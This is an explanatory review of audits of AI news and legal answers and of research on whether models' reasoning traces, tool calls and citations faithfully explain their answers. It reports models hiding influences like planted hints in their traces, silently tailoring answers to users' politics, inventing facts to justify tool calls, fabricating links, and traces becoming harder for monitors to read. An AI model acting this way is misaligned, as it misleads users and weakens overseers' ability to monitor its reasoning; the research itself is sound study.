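Journalists have run most of the other audits. An early one, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), tested eight search assistants, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each assistant excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

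The assistants often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They invented links, cited copies of articles instead of the originals, and could fail to identify a page that an ordinary search would find easily. The paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than the free ones. The test covered finding and naming a source, so it is weak evidence of how often the assistants get the news itself wrong. The systems tested are also well over a year old.

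In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 51% of the answers had significant issues. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) extended this work to 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages, and its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) reports significant issues in 45% of answers. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained major factual errors.

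The second audit covered many more languages and newsrooms, so the fall from 51% to 45% isn't good evidence of progress. The 45% also includes missing context and opinion presented as fact, when they could materially mislead a user, so the relevant number for factual errors is the 20%.

A more recent audit shows how much such combined measures can differ from the rate of factual error. In May 2026, the company Forum AI published an audit of four chatbots' answers to more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. Across all topics, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports errors in about 9% of responses from ChatGPT, 25% from Gemini, 41% from Claude and 43% from Grok. Forum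 AI used AI judges that it had calibrated against experts. These rates are per response, so they depend partly on answer length.

For the benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and reviewed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. It scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. But some answers gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The chatbots were also inconsistent about attributing claims to sources.

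Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but repeating them daily can show whether answers change from one day to the next. A larger audit that runs thousands of questions once can give a good average but can't show this. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) notes that Google's overviews can also change between identical searches seconds apart.

### False claims and fewer refusals

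NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims already in circulation. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, compared with 18% a year earlier. That looks like a sharp decline in accuracy, but part of such an increase can come from chatbots declining less often. If r is the share of questions they decline and f the share of false answers among those they do answer, then

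$$\text{share false} = (1 - r)\,f$$

If the chatbots had declined 30% of the questions in the first year and none in the second, the share of false answers among those they gave would have risen from about 26% to 35%. Almost half of the 17-point increase across all questions would then come from the chatbots no longer declining to answer.

Search can lead a chatbot to refuse fewer questions and to give more false answers. A chatbot that knows nothing about last week's events has good reason to decline a question about them, but with search it can find material for an answer. If a false claim has spread widely and few people have corrected it yet, most of what the chatbot finds may be wrong. Fewer refusals can also mean more correct answers, which the share of false answers alone doesn't measure.

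Models can still produce misinformation after a correction has been published. In a separate trial by Full Fact (2026), several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims, both before and after Full Fact had published articles about them.

### Legal research tools

Some companies sell lawyers tools that search a curated legal database instead of the open web. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 legal questions, some of which contained a false premise. An answer counted as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

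The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Tools with access to real cases can evidently still misread them. For example, a tool can cite a judgment that a higher court has since overturned, or attribute one side's argument to the judge. The tests date from 2024, so current products may do better.

### Errors that remain with search on

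Unlike most of these audits, the legal study included a comparison without search, using GPT-4. But the tools differed from GPT-4 in more than database access, so the gap can't all be attributed to retrieval. Audits without such a comparison measure only the errors that remain in a finished product, so they can't show whether search raised or lowered the error rate.

Retrieval can prevent many errors even when many remain. On questions about US and Canadian news, the chatbots Suzgun and colleagues tested still made errors with search on, but they made far more with it off. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that explaining their results would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval. Google could easily run that test, but outsiders can't switch off retrieval in AI Overviews.

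Error rates also depend on the choice of questions. NewsGuard starts from claims it knows to be false, and HealthBench questions are much longer than typical Google searches. Results on such questions are useful for comparing products or finding weaknesses, but they usually overstate how often an ordinary search goes wrong.

### Whether readers catch the errors

Citations could still reduce the harm from errors if readers used them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested a version of this idea with 560 people in the United States. Each person saw nine questions with answers written by language models. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor falsehood and three a major one. For example, the correct answer to one question was that swallowed gum normally passes through the body. The minor falsehood added to this was that gum can often block the intestines,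 and the major falsehood was that it wraps around the organs and causes laughter.

One group saw only the answers. A second also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | No results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
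| Major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of false answers, whether the results came with the answer or from their own search. The gap in ratings between correct answers and those with a minor falsehood grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Only people who searched for themselves also rated correct answers more highly. Nahar and colleagues found no difference in quality between the two sets of results that would explain this.

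Even with search results, readers still missed a lot, rating answers with a minor falsehood at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. The conditions were favourable, since about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer and the results came from Google rather than from the model's own citations. A model that has copied a false claim from a page will probably cite that page, and a reader who opens it will find the claim confirmed.

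People also check sources less outside an experiment. Agnoli and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis of US adults' recorded web browsing, which found that Google users who see an AI overview click fewer links and rarely open the pages it cites. In the experiment, people who saw search results rated the model lower overall (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 without them), so companies may have little commercial reason to encourage checking.

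## What a faithful explanation is and how it is tested

Checking a citation can show whether a source supports a claim, but not why the model made the claim. People often look for the reason in the model's reasoning trace, which may give a tidy argument for the answer. Researchers can test only indirectly whether that argument produced the answer, because nobody can yet read a large model's whole computation from its weights.

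### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program reached that prediction.

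A correct answer can come with an unfaithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on sums such as 36 plus 59, which it can add correctly. They found that the model combined a memorised pattern, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", with other signals that calculate. When asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the digits column by column and carried the one.

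Suppose another model really does add column by column but takes 6 + 9 to be 14. It answers 94 and writes down exactly those steps. The answer is wrong, but the explanation is faithful, and a reader can see where the error happened.

Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires the steps to be sound, so the explanation of 94 would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to treat right and wrong answers alike. Their definition is more useful for studying factual errors, since wrong answers need explaining most.

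People can't judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each answer, but highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

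They also argue for measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model and kind of question, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it always leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers add something to the question that should influence the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to choose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces contained arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern.

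Later tests mostly state the hint in words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. A judge reads the trace of each influenced case and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

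$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

The best-known rates come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues. According to Young, when a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training a model to reason at length seems to make it more likely to acknowledge hints. Barez and colleagues cite a test by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

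Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier paper. Young used more explicit hints and different judging criteria, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

The choice of judge alone can change the results a lot. One of Young's judges was Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other method passed any trace that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. These are the acknowledgement rates:

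| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The phrase check and Claude Sonnet 4 differ most on traces involving a professor's opinion. A trace can mention the opinion and then present an independent argument for the same option. The phrase check passes such a trace, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

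Young also searched the traces and final answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of traces and 0% of final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap isn't good evidence of that, because a short final answer leaves out most of the trace. Still, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

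In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model received information about a user's outlook and then a question on a topic such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Some prompts summarised the user's politics, while others contained raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer them. A trace passed only if it included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, so mentioning the information was not enough. In all 15 models, when answers matched the user's outlook, the traces included such a decision less often if the model had to infer the outlook, and also if the information arrived through a tool.

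In a separate test, 11 of the models each identified the user's outlook correctly more than 80% of the time. It is less clear how much the outlook influenced their answers. Depending on the condition, 43–58% of answers matched it. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so if every answer took one side or the other, a model that ignored the cues would match the user's outlook about half the time. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, which makes some influence likely. But the user's preference may not have affected some of the answers they count as silently following it.

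Ordinary hint tests have a milder form of this problem, because a model can switch to the hinted option by chance. Let s be the share of hinted runs that switch to it, u the share that would have switched anyway, and t the true acknowledgement rate when the hint mattered. If traces never mention the hint after a chance switch, then

$$\text{measured rate} = t\left(1 - \frac{u}{s}\right)$$

With s at 20% and u at 4%, a model that always acknowledged a hint that mattered would score only 80%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which shows that switches without a hint are common. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. This flaw in the score is most serious when the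 hint points to the right answer. Young's hints pointed to a specific wrong option, which a model is less likely to pick by chance.

A well-run hint test can show that a known factor changed the answer and that the trace left it out. A good score is less informative, because a trace that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a way to look for unfaithfulness without planting a hint. Suppose a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments, perhaps a leaning towards "yes", determined the answers. The paper found unfaithful traces on ordinary questions, though generally fewer from models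 trained to reason.

### Intervention tests

An intervention test alters the trace instead of the question and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of change on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model:

- They cut the trace off partway and made the model answer immediately.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the tested model continued from there.
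- They had another model reword the start of the trace without seeing the question. This checks whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss.
- They replaced the trace with rows of dots, to check whether the model benefits just from having more text to process.

In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%, the correct answer. With 24% changed to 20% in the trace, the model arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written step clearly affected the answer, but the trace doesn't explain why the model chose 4.67%, since 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

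For the cuts, let m(x) be the chance that the model gives its original answer after seeing only the first share x of its trace. The dependence score is the area above this curve:

$$\text{dependence} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(x)\,dx$$

A score of 0 means that cutting the trace never changes the answer. For added mistakes, x is the share of the trace before the mistake. Here are four of the eight question sets:

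| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Dependence, cuts | Dependence, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra questions and fewer than 10% on easy science questions. The logic questions show that a trace can change many answers without improving accuracy, apparently because it makes about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

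Rewording the trace hardly affected accuracy, and rows of dots didn't improve it. The result for dots doesn't hold for many newer models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that meaningless filler text raised some models' accuracy on synthetic tasks by up to 13 percentage points.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often give less faithful reasoning. But the larger model may have been able to answer more of the questions without a trace. A teacher who already knows the answer to a sum can still explain correctly how to get it, and interrupting the explanation wouldn't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues also say that reasoning written after the answer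 is settled isn't necessarily unfaithful.

When an intervention on the trace changes the answer, the model was using the trace, but the trace may still leave out other factors that influenced the answer. An edited trace may also be so unlike the model's normal writing that the model behaves strangely.

Some later tests alter the model instead. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a test by Tutek and colleagues that trains a model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then has it answer the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, the model had apparently relied on the knowledge in that step. The test is generous because it counts a whole trace as faithful if forgetting any one step changes the answer.

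Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let x be the question, c the trace that the model writes for it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. With the hint, these become x<sub>h</sub> and c<sub>h</sub>. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

averaged over many questions. Suppose p is 10% with neither change, 30% when only the question contains the hint, and 40% when the question is clean but the trace is the one written under the hint. The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect 30. In their experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was always clearly above zero, even though they used only traces that didn't mention the hint.

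These tests often give conflicting results. Hint tests on three small models classified at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. Of those traces that the forgetting test could examine, at least half passed it for Llama-3.2-3B, but far fewer did for Gemma-3-4B. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the validation of such tests as an open problem, since each relies on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's more sceptical view that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

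### Whether a trace counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain-of-thought trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

Besides the hint tests, they point to errors that a model corrects without saying so. In one trace, a model gives the longest side of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. Anyone following the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the 13 must have come from somewhere outside the text.

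Barez and colleagues also argue from the way these models compute. A trace presents one step after another, but a model processes information along many routes at once. To find the square root of 144, it might recall that 12 × 12 is 144 while also calculating the root, and deleting either step from the trace might not change the answer. A trace can therefore describe at most part of what happened. This is a good reason to expect traces to be incomplete, but a weaker reason to expect them to be false. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mostly from smaller models.

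Zaman and Srivastava base their reply on that distinction, arguing that a trace that leaves out the professor hint is incomplete but the rest may still describe real reasoning. They sampled many traces for each question. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint reached about 90%. They take this to suggest that a tight length limit causes many of the omissions.

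That result is weaker than it looks. If every trace independently mentions the hint with probability q, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

$$1 - (1-q)^{16}$$

which is already 89% when q is 13%. A user normally reads one trace, and in this example it would leave out the hint 87% of the time. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped at all. The indirect effects are better evidence for their view, because they show that traces can help produce an answer without naming the hint. The version Zaman and Srivastava published in 2026 adds reasoning models and limits the claim. It doesn't say that all traces are faithful, only that a missing mention doesn't prove the opposite.

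Much of the disagreement is about what the reader needs to know. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for C, which then make it more likely to answer C. The arguments are part of the cause, as Zaman and Srivastava say. But a reader would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the professor's opinion, and might trust C more than they should.

METR makes a different defence, comparing the trace to scratch paper, which reveals most when a task is too hard to do without it. A model can use a clue like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the trace may not mention it. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which the model had to decode in several steps, and attached them to maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice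 options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely.

METR examined 21,272 traces from cases where the models couldn't decode the clue without writing out their reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of a model neither showing the main steps nor mentioning the clue. Under the stricter rule that the model must acknowledge using the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. In METR's example, the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and a model might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This trace would pass the looser rule because it shows the calculation, but fail the stricter one because it gives a false source for it.

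The choice of clues makes a high score likely, because a model that can decode a clue only by writing has to write something. That writing could still have been unintelligible, but it almost never was. METR also had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues, which probably made them mention the clues more often. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a parallel study on other models in 2025 and, according to METR, found similar results.

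A trace can also be useful without being faithful. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had used a clue. o3 flagged 99.3% of the traces that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. If only one trace in 100 relied on a clue, about 79% of the flagged traces would be false positives. These results date from 2025, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

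METR's argument gives the least reason to trust a model's reasoning trace on simple factual questions. A model can recall a birthday or a capital city without writing any steps, so whatever it writes beforehand may have little to do with the answer. METR also expects that a model could tell users what they want to hear without this showing in the trace. There is more reason to trust the trace of a long calculation, because the model probably needs the intermediate results it writes down, and a reader can check each of them.

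## Whether traces with tool calls explain the answer

A model that searches leaves a longer trace than one that answers from memory. Yao and colleagues argued that this makes ReAct easier to trust, because readers can see the basis for each action. But while the action log in the trace reliably records each query and the text it returned, the thoughts between calls are only the model's own account.

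### What the log can settle

Readers can use the log to catch false claims in a model's reasoning. If the model writes that an article confirms a date, they can check whether the logged article contains that date. They can't tell from the log whether the article affected the answer, since a model can receive a page without using it.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested which passages matter to a ReAct-style agent answering 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted one passage at a time from what the agent had read and reran the attempt from that point. Their score combined changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps. Deleting the median passage changed none of these. But 35.7% of passages helped the agent but not a model that saw only the passage and the question.

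One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent then searched for her name and found the party. An answer that cites only the page about the party omits the passage that led the agent to it, but the log contains both. Some of the 35.7% may be due to chance, because any net benefit counted and deleting even an irrelevant passage can change what a model writes next.

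### Changing the thoughts in ReAct's examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested whether the thoughts are what makes ReAct work. They used AlfWorld, a text game in which the model has to complete household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. The ReAct prompt contains two worked examples of the same type of task, and they changed only those examples. In one version, all the thoughts came at the start instead of between actions. In another, a stock phrase with no information about the task replaced each thought. In a third, both examples showed a different type of task. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

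| Model | Original | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues infer that the models mostly imitate examples that closely resemble the task, and that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains ReAct's success. Even replacing object names in the examples with synonyms, such as "aerosolbottle" for "spraybottle", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%, though the other models' success rates fell much less or not at all.

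The last column is good evidence that the models depended heavily on similar examples. The evidence that the thoughts didn't help is weaker. GPT-4 solved eight more of the 60 tasks with placebo thoughts, which could be chance. The clearest effect of removing the information from the thoughts was that Claude, the best model, solved 16 fewer tasks, a drop too large to put down to chance easily.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a thought explains the action that follows it. It changes the kind of thoughts the model has to imitate and measures how many tasks the model completes, but a thought can faithfully explain a bad action. Verma and colleagues do report that 40% of the thoughts written by GPT-3.5 Instruct were immediately followed by an action the game didn't allow, so those thoughts were at least poor guides to what to do.

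A later test in the same game changed the thought just before the choice. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model two possible actions and a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of 400 cases. After training with the paper's method, the rate fell to 28.25%. The trained model chose correctly 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% without any, so the reasoning helped, but the model could make most choices correctly without it.

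Verma and colleagues deliberately tested only household planning, and no one seems to have directly repeated their experiment on factual questions. The closest comparison is in the original ReAct experiment, where removing the thoughts lowered scores by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER.

### Tool choices that come before the reasoning

Researchers have since looked inside the model for the choice of whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests where calling a tool was optional. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning. Given one request that led to a tool call and one that didn't, the classifier told them apart more than 90% of the time. Its early prediction also matched the choice readable at the end of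 the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

Correctly predicting which tool a model will call doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because the user's request can make the choice obvious, as when someone asks about the weather and a weather tool is available. Zekun Wu, Ze Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* that a separate program given only the user's request could identify the right tool about as well as a classifier using the model's hidden state.

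Changing the hidden state is a better test, and both teams did this. The method, called steering, averages the hidden states for requests that lead to choice a and for requests that lead to choice b, then adds the difference to the state h for a new request:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

where α sets the strength. Zekun Wu and colleagues used this to switch a model from one tool to another. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, it produced the intended tool in 56–78% of the tool pairs, tested on requests they hadn't used to calculate the averages. Without steering, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time. When a model steered from a weather tool to a search tool was asked about the weather in Tokyo, it even wrote a sensible search query, "weather in Tokyo". The method worked less well on real software tools, with success rates of 23–37% on one set,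 and failed on near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message".

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models' decisions about whether to call a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a call, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared Qwen's reasoning with and without steering in cases from one benchmark where steering had made it call a tool. They agreed on how to classify 58 of these cases. In 53, they judged that Qwen had invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in the other five that it had dismissed an obvious obstacle.

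These results weaken the view that the written reasoning determines whether the model calls a tool. In the "Baby Shark" example, the researchers had steered the model towards a tool call, but somebody reading the trace would think it had misunderstood the request. An unsteered trace could also be a justification for a tendency the model had before it wrote anything, and it would look the same.

They don't refute that view, though. Zekun Wu and colleagues started the tool call in the prompt, so the models wrote no reasoning. That shows a model can choose a tool without written reasoning, but not that written reasoning has no effect when it is present. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the steering could have changed the choice by changing the text. Steering was also more effective when Qwen reasoned first. On one benchmark, it reversed 49% of tool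 calls with reasoning and 18% without. This is hard to explain if the reasoning has no effect on the choice.

One way to separate these routes would be to give the steered model's reasoning to the unsteered model and see which choice it makes, much as Zaman and Srivastava did with hints. Steering may not always work on reasoning models, however. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that in one such model, a classifier could sometimes predict the final answer early, but steering rarely changed that answer.

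Changing the reasoning directly can have a much larger effect. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave the move it eventually chose an average probability of 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. This rose to 92% by the last quarter. When the researchers replaced the start of the reasoning with text from another position in the maze, the model gave the other position's move a probability of 60–67% and its original move only 13–17%.

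Okcu and colleagues also added a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the preferred move when the model's confidence in its eventual choice was below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases. Steering the hidden states near the end of the reasoning produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random change. These results show that the text can change the action, but they don't prove that the model's own sentences have as much influence, because an added sentence works partly like an instruction.

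The difference between these results may come from the tasks. It is often obvious whether a request needs a tool, whereas a route through a maze has to be worked out. METR made the same distinction for hints, finding that models write down the steps they need. Even in the maze, the model's preferred move had almost always settled before an explicit decision appeared in the trace, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

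Reasoning text may also have less influence on answers about well-known facts. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that gave almost the same answer after researchers altered its reasoning to deny that humans cause global warming. The paper takes this as a sign that the reasoning was only a justification, but one case can't rule out that the agent corrected a premise that contradicted everything else it had learned.

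### When the action doesn't follow from the reasoning

A trace can also be inconsistent with the action it is supposed to explain, though the measured rate depends on the method. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied models playing poker. When the models had to write their decision on a separate line, only 0.7–1.8% of actions contradicted it. When a program instead searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", 22–26% of actions appeared to contradict the stated decision, but the program often picked up an option that the model had mentioned and then rejected.

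The larger gap was between the reasoning and the stated decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify staying in. It repeated its rule, to raise if the first number was more than five points above the second, but then decided to call. Wang found that such misapplied rules made up about a third of Haiku's classifiable errors and 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. In 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications, the decision was more cautious than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions.

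If the model had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Something other than the rule, probably a general tendency towards caution, must have affected the decision. In this hand, Haiku did add that its cards were only marginal, so the trace did contain some sign of caution. But Haiku wrote this after the decision, and it may be a justification.

For factual questions, the closest evidence comes from Yun Zhou, Aosong Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*. They examined agents trained to search by reinforcement learning and asked whether each part of the trace followed from the part before it. For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, the results were:

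| Link in the trace | Share judged consistent |
|---|---|
| From thought to search query | 82% |
| From search results to next thought | 56% |
| From last thought to answer | 46% or 77%, depending on the test |

The searches mostly fit the thoughts, but barely more than half of the thoughts made proper use of what the search had returned. A reader who assumes that a thought summarises the page above it will often be wrong, but can check because the log contains the page. Zhou and colleagues then rewarded the agent for consistency as well as correct answers, which improved the thoughts' use of search results by around 14% and also raised accuracy.

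These are judgements about whether the text is coherent, so they can't establish what caused the answer. The model could already have had the answer and written a perfectly consistent trace to fit it. A trace can also fail to reflect information in the model's hidden states. Sun and colleagues found that their hidden-state classifier predicted whether a tool was needed much better than the model's own written reasoning did.

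### Citations for what the model already knew

A citation also works as an explanation, because it implies that the answer came from the cited page. But a page can support a claim that the model would have made anyway. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, the citation is correct, but the model could probably have given the same answer without the page.

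Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the model's context, supports the statement and causally influenced it. They call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. The checks on AI Overviews tested only whether the source supports the statement, so they would pass a post-rationalised citation.

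To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer with citations:

1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to the end of a document that the model hadn't cited for that statement.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered document for the statement, it seems to have matched words instead of using the document's content.

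When its answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the missing comparison, a run without the added words:

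$$\text{effect of the words} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{added}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{not added})$$

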